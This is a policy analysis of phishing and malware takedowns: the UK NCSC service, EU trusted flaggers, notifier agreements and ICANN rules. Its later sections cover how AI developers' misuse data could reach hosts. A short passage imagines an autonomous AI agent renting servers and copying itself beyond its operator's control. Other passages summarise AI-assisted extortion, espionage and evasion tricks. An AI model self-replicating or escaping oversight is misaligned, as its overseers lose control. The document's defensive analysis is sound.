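Britain hosted 5.3% of global phishing in June 2016 and about 2% by 2018. The NCSC has used the decline as evidence of success, but its *Active Cyber Defence* report on 2019 acknowledges that the number of phishing campaigns hosted in Britain had stayed roughly the same since 2016. The share fell because phishing grew elsewhere. If the British total was constant, global phishing would have had to reach about 2.7 times its June 2016 level.

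The service may have kept Britain from getting its share of this growth, but criminals may also have preferred large foreign hosts because they were cheaper or more convenient. In its report on 2022, the NCSC claimed to have made Britain less attractive to scammers, but that claim has less support than its statement in the same sentence that it couldn't directly attribute the trend to the service.

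Namecheap, an American registrar and host, provides stronger evidence. In January 2021 it hosted nearly 70% of phishing campaigns that imitated the British government, and the median campaign there stayed up for 66 hours. According to the NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence* report on 2021, the agency gave Namecheap these statistics and agreed with it on a way to escalate urgent cases. By April the median had fallen to under two hours, though Namecheap deserves some of the credit because it was already changing its abuse procedures.

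Criminals then moved to other hosts. Phishing campaigns impersonating the government fell only from 11,286 in 2020 to 11,001 in 2021, so faster removal doesn't seem to have made many criminals give up. But it did reduce the time people had to fall for the pages. Multiplying campaigns by their average time online gives about 2.0 million hours in 2020 and 1.5 million in 2021, a drop of 23%. The 2019 total was only 0.9 million, however, so the public was still more exposed in 2021 than before the pandemic.

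Criminals can also change the brand they imitate. The tax authority, HMRC, dropped out of the world's 20 most imitated brands after it made its email addresses harder to forge and the NCSC kept removing the fake sites. Campaigns imitating TV Licensing increased, and by 2019 slightly outnumbered those imitating HMRC.

The median time online depends on criminals' choice of host as well as on Netcraft's work. It fell in August and October 2019 because many campaigns were on Microsoft's servers, where the median was one hour. A buyer should therefore compare removal times host by host. Fake shops were much harder to remove. Their overall median was 481 hours in 2021, partly because criminals kept them on hosts that responded slowly or not at all.

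### What Britain has kept, closed and added

*Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0* narrows the NCSC's role in the second phase of the programme to services the market can't provide. The NCSC plans to hand most successful new services to another part of government or a company within three years.

The NCSC scheduled two older services, Web Check and Mail Check, to close by 31 March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Set to Retire Web Check and Mail Check Tools* (2025). These helped organisations find weaknesses in their own websites and email, which commercial products also do. Early Warning was to continue, according to Red Sift's *A guide to NCSC Mail Check and Web Check changes*. The Takedown Service and public email reporting were still running in 2026. The NCSC is also planning Cyber Shield, a programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response" (defence that uses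 AI agents), according to its *Cyber Shield* (2026).

Share and Defend, launched in May 2024, protects people from sites that are still online. The NCSC combines domains from takedowns, public reports, commercial feeds and the filter it provides for public-sector networks. It sends them to internet providers in near real time, according to Computer Weekly. When a customer clicks a link to a listed domain, the provider's name server blocks the lookup and the page doesn't load. Customers don't have to install anything.

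By December 2025, internet providers had blocked almost a billion attempts to reach scam sites in less than a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Cyber Service for Telcos Blocks One Billion Malicious Site Attempts*. This isn't the number of people who avoided fraud, since one person may try a link several times and many visitors to a scam site wouldn't have handed over any money.

Name-server blocking is most useful against fake shops and other sites whose hosts don't respond. It also covers phones, where the NCSC found in 2019 that Google's browser warnings stopped a much smaller share of phishing than on desktops. But it blocks whole domains, so a provider can't block one phishing page on a hacked site without blocking the rest of the site. It also doesn't protect customers who use a different name server.

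### Other national models

Governments elsewhere have chosen different points at which to intervene:

| Model | Legal power | Funding | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Takedown Service | None; it can only ask | Government | Attacks hosted in Britain, and many that target British people from abroad |
| The Dutch AbuseHUB | None; providers join voluntarily | The economics ministry helped to fund it | Infected machines on members' networks |
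| Switzerland's rules for .ch domains | The registry must block a domain used for phishing or malware if a recognised authority asks | The registry, from domain fees | .ch domains, wherever the site is hosted |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, a 2025 law | Duties and fines for industries the government selects | Mostly the companies | Banks, telephone companies and some online platforms first, rather than web hosts |

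Switzerland can stop a phishing domain even if the host refuses to help, but this power doesn't switch off the server or extend to .com addresses. AbuseHUB complements a takedown service but doesn't replace one. Australia makes companies bear more of the cost of preventing fraud, but the first companies it targets mostly carry payments and messages rather than host scam sites.

### Choosing between four approaches

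A government that mainly wants to protect its own brands should probably buy takedowns. The service can start quickly, needs no new law and works abroad, if hosts cooperate. Extending it to every attack hosted in the country also helps victims elsewhere and covers sites that no brand owner would pay to remove.

Funding a nonprofit such as Shadowserver helps with vulnerable and infected machines, which no client pays takedown firms to handle. The same scanners also serve many countries. But network owners still have to act on the reports.

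A British law compelling hosts to remove sites would have limited reach. Two American companies, Namecheap and the email service Sendgrid, accounted for half of the phishing that impersonated government in 2021. British hosts had about 2% of the world's phishing, and in 2022 the median phishing page hosted in Britain was gone in seven hours without compulsion. A legal deadline would help more with fake shops hosted in Britain, which stayed up for a median of 414 hours. It would need an appeal procedure, because a host facing a fine might remove an innocent customer's site to be safe.

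Blocking by internet providers works regardless of where the host is or whether it responds to takedown requests, but like any blocklist, it protects only the networks that use it.

The best combination for a country in Britain's position is to buy takedowns where hosts cooperate, block sites where they don't, and spend some of the budget on shared detection. Legal orders make sense for domestic hosts that repeatedly ignore clear evidence. A country with a large hosting industry would have more reason to start with legal orders.

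### Accountability and reliance on Netcraft

In *UK Active Cyber Defence* (2019), Stevens, O'Brien and colleagues, who had met NCSC staff, judged the programme promising and cost-effective. They noted that the NCSC had no legal power to impose it and wasn't seeking any. They argued that because the NCSC belongs to an intelligence agency, it would have to rely on transparency and partnership, and they warned against mission creep.

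Levy answered the censorship objection in 2016 by saying that a filter with an easy opt-out would make a poor censorship tool, and that the NCSC would list sites only for malware, phishing and other security threats, regardless of what users saw on them. The second argument is weaker for fake shops and investment scams, because people have to judge a page's content to know that it is fraudulent. Removing these sites is still reasonable, but the limit on what the NCSC acts against is now less clear than the one Levy described.

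Participating companies, rather than the NCSC, have the final say over which sites they block, according to Computer Weekly. The NCSC also reviews the rules for its public-sector filter to avoid blocking legitimate sites. A small business listed by mistake also needs to know who listed it, how to get a quick correction, and whom to ask for an independent review if the NCSC refuses.

Netcraft has done the takedown work for the NCSC since 2016. It finds the attacks, requests their removal and checks whether they are gone, so the NCSC depends on Netcraft's own data to judge how well the takedowns work. If Netcraft overlooked a type of scam, that scam could be missing from both the takedowns and the statistics. A long contract also gives the firm experience and contacts that a new supplier would need time to build.

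The NCSC has reduced this dependence somewhat by sharing public reports with other firms, and the Financial Conduct Authority's separate purchase shows that agencies can buy takedowns independently. Suppliers can also be changed, as happened with the public-sector filter, which Nominet, the registry for .uk, built with the NCSC and which Cloudflare and Accenture now run. For takedowns, the NCSC could keep copies of all case records and pay a second firm to recheck a random sample. That firm should also search for attacks independently, because rechecking Netcraft's cases wouldn't reveal attacks Netcraft missed.

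## Getting reports prioritised: trusted flaggers and trusted notifiers

Even a government's takedown request can wait behind thousands of others at an abuse desk. A notifier can get priority in two ways. In the European Union, a national authority can make an organisation a trusted flagger, and online platforms must then give its reports priority. Anywhere in the world, a registry, registrar or host can agree to treat someone as a trusted notifier, but the agreement binds only the company that made it.

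### What EU law requires of hosts and platforms

The legal route to getting reports prioritised comes from the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. Under the DSA, a hosting service is any company that stores information for its customers, and an online platform is a hosting service that also spreads this information to the public, such as a social network or a marketplace. Web hosting and cloud computing don't count as platforms when they only provide the infrastructure for somebody else's website, so a company that rents out virtual servers is normally just a hosting service.

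Article 16 applies to all hosting services. They must let anyone report illegal content electronically, and a full report contains:

- an explanation of why the content is illegal
- its exact location, such as a URL
- the notifier's name and email address, except in reports of child sexual abuse
- a statement that the notifier believes the report to be accurate and complete

The host must confirm receipt, decide in a timely and careful way, and tell the notifier what it decided.

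A good report also puts legal pressure on the host. Hosts aren't liable for illegal content they don't know about, but once they know, they have to act quickly to keep this protection. A report gives a host that knowledge if a diligent host could recognise from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the content is illegal. A screenshot of a fake bank login page with its full address might be enough, but an IP address and the word "botnet" almost certainly wouldn't be.

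Article 22, which creates trusted flagger status, covers only online platforms. It appears under the heading for additional rules on platforms in the copy of the law in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. People often assume that trusted flaggers get priority at hosting companies too, which may be because of the rules on flaggers' annual reports. According to the text in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*, flaggers must count their notices by provider of "hosting" services, a term that includes platforms.

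| Duty under the DSA | Company that rents out servers | Online platform |
|---|---|---|
| Accept reports from anyone (Article 16) | Yes | Yes |
| Give customers reasons for removing their content (Article 17) | Yes, with some exceptions | Yes, with some exceptions |
| Let customers appeal within the company (Article 20) | No | Yes |
| Give priority to trusted flaggers (Article 22) | No | Yes |
| Act against people who misuse reporting (Article 23) | No | Yes |

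The last three duties generally don't apply to platforms with fewer than 50 employees and low turnover.

Under Article 23, a platform must warn people who frequently send clearly unfounded reports, and then stop processing their reports for a while. It must take similar steps against users who frequently post clearly illegal content. If a trusted flagger sends many inaccurate notices, the platform must tell the national authority, which can suspend the flagger's status during an investigation and then revoke it.

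A trusted flagger that reports a botnet controller to a server-rental company therefore has the same legal position as anyone else, though the company may still choose to read the flagger's report first.

### Who the trusted flaggers are

An applicant for trusted flagger status must show that it is expert at finding and reporting illegal content, independent of online platforms, and diligent, accurate and objective in its work. As proof, the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, requires accounts, details of the directors' other interests, a sworn statement about funding, and the applicant's procedures for identifying illegal content, according to its *Article 22 Trusted Flaggers Guidance Document* (2024). The regulator aims to decide within three to four months of receiving everything it needs.

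Applying for trusted flagger status can be a lot of work. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers for *There is literally zero funding* (2026). One said their organisation's application took six to seven months and more than 200 hours of staff time. The status comes with no money, and another interviewee knew of organisations that hadn't applied for that reason.

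Only organisations based in the EU can apply for trusted flagger status, according to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. This excludes abuse.ch AG, which is Swiss, unless it sets up an organisation in a member state.

There were 46 trusted flaggers in late October 2025. By 6 November 2026 there were 90, in 22 member states, as Jahangir (2026) reported in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*. They include child-protection hotlines, consumer groups, fact-checkers, anti-piracy firms and a few financial supervisors.

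Few trusted flaggers work on the kinds of abuse that Shadowserver or Spamhaus report. In the European Commission's list from spring 2026, about a third of the flaggers covered scams and fraud, and about a third covered intellectual property. None listed malware as its area. Even CERT.LV, Latvia's computer incident response team, had the status for "cyber violence". The law doesn't prevent flaggers from covering malware, though. National authorities together drew up a list of possible areas that includes phishing, malware and ransomware, with the last two under unsafe and illegal products.

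Trusted flaggers send only about 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive, according to a European Commission figure cited by the consumer group Euroconsumers (2026). Their share of removals could be higher, because other notices are probably less accurate.

The EU's public database of platforms' moderation decisions is a poor measure of the flaggers' work. One flagger told Sekwenz and colleagues that it had submitted dozens of reports, of which perhaps fewer than ten appeared there. Another suspected that platforms were attributing removals of illegal content to breaches of their own terms of service.

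Priority doesn't necessarily make reporting easy. One platform sent a flagger a link that worked for an hour and accepted at most ten URLs. Another flagger had been able to report to Meta by email, but later had to use a form that accepted only 20 URLs at a time. URLhaus received about 300 malware links a day in its first ten months. If all of them had been on Meta's services, a flagger would have had to fill in the form about 15 times a day.

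### Agreements with registries, registrars and hosts

Private agreements can cover companies and kinds of abuse that Article 22 doesn't. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Trusted Notifiers* (2022) provides a framework for agreements with registries and registrars, and much of it would also work for hosts. It distinguishes several relationships that people tend to group together:

| Relationship | How it works |
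|---|---|
| Trusted notifier with a formal agreement | The company and the notifier agree in writing what a report must contain and what happens next |
| Local police with power to seize domains | The company may act on their reports without a court order or a written agreement |
| Habitual notifier | The company has no agreement with the notifier but trusts it because its past reports were good |
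| Verifier | The company asks an outside expert about a report from somebody else |
| Mandatory notification | The company must act, for example because of a court order |

A registry may trust a hotline's reports on child abuse images but not its reports on phishing, and another registry may not trust the hotline at all. Companies can also withdraw their trust.

To qualify, a notifier has to know its subject and understand how the company works. It also has to send reports the company can act on, without overwhelming the abuse desk. The company may ask for statistics on the accuracy of past reports, before signing and during the agreement, or require an outside reviewer to check how the notifier identifies abuse.

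The most important term is what the company will do when a report arrives. It may promise only to look at the report sooner, or it may agree to suspend the domain without checking. Suspending without checking makes sense for child sexual abuse images, which the company's staff may not be legally allowed to view. It is harder to justify for phishing, where staff can usually open the page, though PhishLabs' automated "killswitches" already work this way.

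An agreement should also settle who pays if the company suspends the wrong domain and its owner sues. The notifier can promise to cover the company's legal costs and any damages (indemnification), or promise only to help with the company's defence. A large takedown firm can probably afford to indemnify the company, but a single mistake could bankrupt a small nonprofit that did so.

Appeals are the weakest part of the framework. If a domain's owner successfully challenges a suspension, the notifier should accept the result. But the framework lets the company decide whether to tell the owner about the suspension and whether to disclose that the agreement exists, so someone could lose a domain without finding out who reported it. A fair agreement would require the company to name the notifier, explain the reason for the suspension and review any objection within a few days, unless this would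 endanger somebody or help a criminal.

Online platforms run similar schemes. A European Commission study found 47 voluntary ones, of which platforms ran 31, civil society groups 12 and governments four, according to *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026). The 47 include YouTube's Priority Flagger programme and Meta's Trusted Partner programme. Non-EU organisations that can't become trusted flaggers may be able to join one of these schemes instead.

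### What ICANN's contracts add

A notifier doesn't need special status to report abuse under ICANN's contracts with registrars and registries. Since 5 April 2024, a registrar has had to act promptly to stop or disrupt abuse when it has "actionable evidence" that a domain is being used for malware, botnets, phishing, pharming, or spam that delivers any of these. Evidence is actionable if the registrar can reasonably decide from it whether the abuse is real. For phishing, this could be a screenshot, the full URL and the name of the bank that the page imitates.

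ICANN also expects registrars to investigate incomplete reports. They should check what they can easily see for themselves, such as the page at the reported address and the customer's account activity. Registrars therefore shouldn't reject a researcher's report just because it leaves out a detail.

A registry has more choice. It can suspend the domain itself or send the evidence to the registrar, and either satisfies the contract.

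The registrar has no fixed deadline for responding, but if ICANN's compliance staff ask, it has to explain why its response was prompt given the likely harm. The receipt must name the registrar and the domain and give the date of the report, so a notifier who gets no response can use it to show ICANN when the registrar learned of the abuse.

These duties will continue to cover only the reported domain unless ICANN adopts the GNSO's proposal on linked domains.

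### The Trusted Notifier Network and who bears the costs

A trusted notifier agreement with one registry is of little use with another, and few notifiers can negotiate with hundreds of companies. The Trusted Notifier Network, a nonprofit proposed in 2026, would vet notifiers once for all its members. Its founder describes the proposal in an article for CircleID.

He argues that the industry has spent too long debating who is responsible for abuse and should ask who pays for it. A criminal imposes costs on a bank, and the bank hires a takedown firm. The firm keeps its costs down by sending large numbers of automated notices. Registrars and hosts then have to check these notices at their own expense, and they risk being sued if they act on a bad one. To limit these costs, they define abuse more narrowly and demand more evidence, so some scams stay online at the public's expense.

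In his example, a firm finds 1,000 possible cases for a bank and knows that 100 are doubtful. It reports all 1,000 to every company in the chain, because bad notices cost it nothing. The network would require each notice to be:

- verified with the victim or brand owner
- indemnified by the victim, so that the company acting on it is protected
- reviewed by a person, with no fully automated notices
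- accurate, with each notifier right at least 98% of the time

Notifiers who failed to meet the network's standards would face probation, suspension or expulsion. In return, the network asks registrars, hosts and platforms to review its notices first. If enough of them agreed, a takedown firm could lose most of its clients if it were expelled, so it would have a strong reason to leave out the 100 doubtful cases.

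The diagnosis agrees with what Hutchings and colleagues heard in interviews, that senders lost almost nothing by making false claims. The remedy is less convincing. A firm that has to stay above 98% accuracy will avoid difficult cases, which are the ones the founder complains that companies neglect. The accuracy rate will also depend on who decides which notices were wrong and how many mistakes people catch. At 98%, a firm could still be wrong about 20 of every 1,000 notices it sends.

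Checking with the victim and having a person review each notice also takes time, which matters for phishing pages that do most of their damage within hours. The rules would exclude URLhaus's automatic emails. They also don't suit reports about botnet controllers, because there is often no brand owner to confirm the abuse or promise to pay the host's legal costs.

The proposal also doesn't yet pay hosts anything. The founder cites an estimate that the anti-phishing market was worth $2.84 billion in 2025 and wants some of that money to reach the companies that remove phishing pages. His only concrete example so far is that hosts would save money by checking fewer bad notices. Paying hosts a small fee for each notice would be more direct, but it would give them a reason to want more notices.

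### Which status suits which notifier

Suppose a malware researcher in Vienna tracks botnet controllers in her spare time. She can't become a trusted flagger because the status is only for organisations. She could found one, but its reports would get priority only on platforms, such as a public code-sharing site where someone has posted malware. Most of the controllers she tracks are on rented servers, where that priority wouldn't apply.

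She would do better to send malware links to abuse.ch and report controllers directly to the few hosts where she finds the most of them. If her evidence is consistently good, those hosts may start treating her as a habitual notifier, which requires no paperwork. She could later ask for a written agreement, but shouldn't promise to pay a host's legal costs. For domains, she can rely on ICANN's rules and keep the receipts for her reports.

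Trusted flaggers get priority when they report criminals imitating a bank on social networks, but usually not when the imitation is on a website. No commercial bank is on the spring 2026 list of trusted flaggers. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026) names the "Bank of Ireland" as a flagger, but the body on the list is the Central Bank of Ireland, which supervises banks. The list also includes the Estonian banking association and ABI Lab, a research centre for Italian banks.

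The bank should therefore ask its national association to apply for trusted flagger status, since the DSA encourages industry associations to do so for their members. The bank still needs a takedown firm for fake websites, and should ask which hosts, registrars and registries have agreed in writing to prioritise the firm's reports. If enough of those companies join the Trusted Notifier Network, the bank could also look for a firm that is a member.

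A child-safety hotline benefits from both routes. Many are already trusted flaggers, and the Irish Internet Hotline recently received the status for three years, according to Telecompaper's *Irish regulator awards Trusted Flagger status to three groups*. But hotlines also find abuse images on ordinary web hosts. The hotline eco has run for 30 years reports to both platforms and hosting providers.

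For those hosts and for registries, a hotline should seek written agreements that allow removal without a second check. It should also seek agreements with foreign companies so that it can contact them directly. In Moore and Clayton's study, Britain's hotline went through intermediaries to reach them.

### Censorship and due process

Critics see trusted flaggers as a way for governments to control speech. Kwaśniewski (2026), in *Brussels is finishing its censorship machine*, calls them the final part of a system for deciding what Europeans may say online, and argues that the faults are in the design, not just the drafting. The European Commission replies that flaggers can't order removals. The platform decides, and flaggers must publish annual reports and can lose their status.

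That reply is correct about the law but doesn't cover what happens in practice. *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026) warns that platforms may check a trusted flagger's notices less thoroughly. If a platform removes whatever a flagger reports, the flagger has effectively made the decision. The two free-speech organisations also point out that a flagger's status is valid throughout the EU, though the same post can be illegal in one member state and legal in another.

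The objection is strongest when the flagger is a state body. EDRi's *Trusted Flaggers guide for designation* (2023) argues that giving police the status turns them into judges and undermines the presumption of innocence. Under the DSA's preamble, trusted flaggers can include police units that report terrorist content, though none had the status in November 2026.

The European Commission tried to address this in draft guidelines in May 2026, which recommended that authorities with the power to order removals shouldn't also be trusted flaggers, because platforms might mistake their notices for orders. A department within such an authority could still qualify if it was sufficiently independent and had no such power itself. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers* welcomes this rule but notes that a police unit without that power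 may still be investigating the person whose content it reports.

On 27 October 2026 the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU border agency, should seek trusted flagger status to report content from people smugglers. Frontex could also ask national authorities to issue removal orders. It wouldn't issue them itself, so the proposal may comply with the wording of the draft rule, but a platform that ignored a Frontex notice would know that an order might follow. According to Jahangir, a coalition of 28 rights organisations asked the Commission to withdraw the plan. The coalition has the better argument, since an agency that can request orders has little need for a second, less formal channel. The guidelines were still a draft in mid-November and won't be binding.

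These concerns matter less for malware and phishing than for political speech. A platform can test a suspicious file, and a bank can confirm that a login page isn't its own. Breaking into computers is also a crime in every member state. Fake shops and investment scams are harder to confirm because somebody has to judge whether the seller is honest.

For customers of hosting companies, the greater danger is losing a whole server because of one mistaken report. The DSA usually entitles them to an explanation but not to an appeal within the company. They can sue or rely on their contract, but a small business may fail before a court decides. Hosts that give some notifiers priority should therefore offer customers a quick review, even though the law doesn't require it.

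### Software that has harmed nobody

Suppose an autonomous AI agent rents servers with its operator's money and copies itself onto them, but hasn't attacked or deceived anyone. A researcher notices and wants the host to investigate before the agent does any damage. None of the legal categories clearly helps her.

Under the DSA, content is illegal only if it breaks EU or national law, either in itself or through the activity it relates to. The authorities' list of possible areas isn't exhaustive, but adding an area doesn't make anything illegal. Running an agent on a paid-for server generally isn't illegal. A report under ICANN's contracts has to involve malware, a botnet or another listed abuse, and the agent may not use a domain at all. The Trusted Notifier Network would want a victim to confirm the report, but there is no victim in this case.

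A private agreement could cover the agent, because the host and the notifier can choose what the agreement covers, as long as the host's terms of service allow the host to act. A host could, for example, ban software that rents servers or copies itself without a named person in charge, and prioritise a particular research group's reports of it. The group would have no accuracy record at first, and a company's legitimate test might look exactly like an agent that has escaped its operator's control. The agreement should therefore promise a quick review rather than automatic suspension. The host could start by asking the customer who is responsible for the agent and whether that person can stop it.

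## Using misuse indicators from AI developers

A researcher who finds an AI agent on a rented server can usually see only which machines it contacts. The company that runs the agent's language model can see much more, because the agent sends it a request at almost every step. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google look for misuse of their models and publish some of what they find. These findings could help hosts remove servers, but so far they have mostly led the developers to ban accounts.

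### What a developer sees

Suppose a criminal installs an agent program on a rented server and connects it to a developer's model. The program sends the model a task, and the model replies with text, code or a tool call (an instruction to run a command). The program runs the command and sends back the result. The developer can therefore read the commands and their results without access to the server.

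To judge how dangerous a banned account was, Anthropic combines the account's activity across its products with alerts from its safety filters and outside threat data, according to Anthropic's *LLM ATT&CK Navigator*. Only some of what a developer has would help a host:

| What the developer has | What it may reveal | Value to a host |
|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as an email address | Other accounts or crimes of the same person | Useful if the same email address opened a hosting account |
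| Payment details | Stolen or shared cards | Similar, but harder to share |
| Connecting IP address | The server running the agent, or a proxy in front of it | High for a rented server, low for a shared proxy |
| Prompts and uploaded files | The operator's aims and targets | Background |
| Generated code | Addresses of controllers, and how the malware behaves | High, once somebody has confirmed the address |
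| Tool calls and their results | What the agent did, when, and to which machines | High, if the host can match them with its traffic records |

Account details can identify a victim instead of the attacker when the attacker uses stolen API keys, the passwords that let a program use a model. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacker used stolen keys to attack European political parties for a month. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the hacker's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

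Tool calls need similar care, because many of the addresses in them belong to the agent's targets rather than the attacker. Models also generate false information. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, its model Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work. A developer should therefore confirm that an address exists and behaves as the transcript suggests before reporting it.

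Some details are useful only when compared with other evidence. For example, OpenAI (2025) found that an email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. A host could search its own customer records for the same address.

Anthropic's 2026 report describes how LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to write articles for about 70 fake news sites, all of which ran behind a single deployment. The report includes the deployment's identifier, which is one of its best leads for hosting companies because a host could use it to find the customer behind all the sites at once. The host might still leave the sites online, since invented news isn't malware or phishing.

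Developers can also see preparations for an attack. Attackers mostly use AI on their own machines, where defenders can't see it (Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues, *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, 2026). Of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in a year, 67.3% had used AI to make attack tools such as malware (Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, 2026). If the malware contains the address of the server that will control it, the developer could warn that server's host before anyone is attacked. But the host would find nothing suspicious in its traffic records yet, and its terms of service might not allow it to act against an attack that is only planned.

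### What a developer may have to hold back

A developer can't simply forward the whole conversation to a host. European data protection law treats an IP address as personal data if somebody can reasonably link it to a person. The law allows the use of such data for network security, but only as far as necessary. Sharing an address and a time is much easier to justify than sharing a month of prompts. The prompts may also contain data stolen from victims or, if the attacker used a stolen key, the key owner's legitimate work.

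Sometimes the developer has no conversation to share, because some business customers pay for a service that doesn't keep their prompts. Anthropic found a platform that used such a service to hide the work of virologists in countries where Claude isn't available.

Police may also want a server to stay online while they copy its data or identify its operator, and a host could ruin the investigation by contacting the customer. This can justify a delay, but the argument is weaker once the developer has banned the operator's accounts, because the ban itself alerts the operator, who may move to another server within hours. Unless police object, the developer should notify the host at the same time as it bans the accounts.

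### Three cases from detection to sharing

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to extort money from at least 17 organisations in about a month. The targets included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the criminal break in, and sorted the stolen data. It also wrote ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a detector for similar activity.

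The espionage campaign was discovered in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic spent ten days working out the campaign's extent and banned accounts as it found them.

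The group mostly used standard, free security-testing tools and ran some of them on dedicated machines. Feeds of known malware would have contained little about such machines, so Anthropic's records could have been especially useful to whoever hosted them.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as many of the people on them. During two weeks in April, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio also recruited real people, roughly one for every three personas, to make video calls and convince users that the apps were authentic.

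| Case | What Anthropic shared | With whom | Indicators it published | Server removals it reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, August 2025 | Technical indicators | Unnamed "key partners" | None | None |
| Espionage, November 2025 | Notifications and information about the attack | Authorities, unnamed industry partners, affected organisations | None | None |
| Dating apps, September 2026 | App publishers' identities and tricks for passing app-store review; findings about other AI models | Apple and Google; other AI developers | Three domains and a subdomain, one IP address, a system on Google Cloud, two app identifiers | None |

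Partners may have removed servers in any of these cases without Anthropic reporting it. When Anthropic writes that it shared information "where appropriate", readers can't tell whether a host received any of it or acted on it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists governments, threat-intelligence partners and the public as the usual recipients and doesn't mention hosts.

The dating-app indicators also came too late, and with too little detail, for a host to act on if it first saw them in the public report. The IP address belonged to a US proxy that carried the operation's traffic in April, five months before publication, and Anthropic gave no exact time. Google was in a better position because it ran both an app store and the cloud service behind the apps. Anthropic gave it the app-store details directly, but doesn't report whether Google's cloud staff received anything or shut down the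 system.

The word "disrupted" in these reports can also be misleading. In its section on weapons, Anthropic defines it as banning every account it could link to the actor, and says this shut down the whole operation. But one group in that section, a missile-development team in Yemen, had already built simulation software that worked without Claude.

The September report comes closest to describing a server takedown in its biology section. In May 2026, Anthropic and its partners took down relay networks that the virologists' platform used to reach Claude from blocked countries. It isn't clear whether the partners removed servers or only closed accounts. The operator was using Claude again within days.

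### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have done

OpenAI's published responses are similar to Anthropic's. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two groups of probably Chinese accounts that OpenAI banned for producing covert political posts. The social network X appears to have suspended some of the linked accounts independently of OpenAI. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts used by a Cambodian scam operation and blocked new registrations.

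In October, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence operation and gave information on both to the relevant authorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). This isn't evidence that anyone removed a website or server.

Google can do more without outside help because it develops models, runs a cloud and employs a large security team. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Google's own model, Gemini, and of other companies' AI tools. In November 2025 Google reported disabling the "assets" linked to PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that prompted Gemini for rewrites of its own code. This goes further than promising to share information, though "assets" could mean accounts and access keys rather than servers.

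According to Ubergizmo's *Google Gemini AI Exploited In Massive International Cybercrime Scam* (2026), Google also started legal action in June 2026 against Outsider Enterprise, a Chinese cybercrime network that it accused of exploiting Gemini. A lawsuit doesn't take anything offline until a court issues an order.

A clearer example of a lawsuit leading to a takedown came in December 2024, when Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into its AI services and sold that access to others. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, much as court orders later helped it take over StealC domains. Lawsuits make sense for a large, lasting operation, but they are far too slow for a server that a criminal plans to abandon within a day.

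### Sharing channels and whether hosts take part

Developers mostly describe direct exchanges. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a Kenyan political campaign that posed as spontaneous public opinion. All Eyes on Wagner, a research project on Russian influence, helped Anthropic find a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

Public reports help too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) credits an Anthropic report with revealing that an influence operation was the work of someone OpenAI had banned the year before. Microsoft and Anthropic each reported part of another case. In July 2026 Microsoft described attacks on guests using hotel Wi-Fi, and in September Anthropic reported that a Russian espionage group using the same method had relied on Claude.

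Three organised channels might also carry such information:

| Channel | Who takes part | Use to hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Developers of the most advanced models, which agreed in 2025 to share information on threats | Amazon, Google and Microsoft are members and run clouds; an ordinary host doesn't qualify |
| AI-ISAC, an information-sharing centre that the US government proposed in July 2025 | Intended for critical infrastructure, under the Department of Homeland Security | Uncertain; the proposal doesn't focus on hosting abuse |
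| Global Signal Exchange, for signs of scams | Google, Amazon, Cifas and others | Suited to scam domains, less so to servers that an agent uses for break-ins |

Anthropic doesn't mention any of these channels in its accounts of the three cases. Membership doesn't guarantee that information reaches the right employee. For example, Amazon's AI researchers could learn through the Forum about an agent on Amazon's cloud without anyone telling the company's abuse desk. The many smaller hosts where criminals rent servers have no comparable channel.

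A developer could reach many hosts through Shadowserver's daily reports by supplying addresses, times and a short description, without having to find each host's contact. But a daily report is too slow when an agent is attacking somebody right now, so the developer should then contact the host directly.

### Models the developer doesn't serve

Indicators from a developer cover only the models it runs. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine or a rented server, where its developer sees no prompts or tool calls and has no account to ban.

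In its September report, Anthropic describes a consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on local models, so banning the consultant cut off his engineering help but didn't affect the platform. OpenAI notes in its June 2026 report that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models on local machines.

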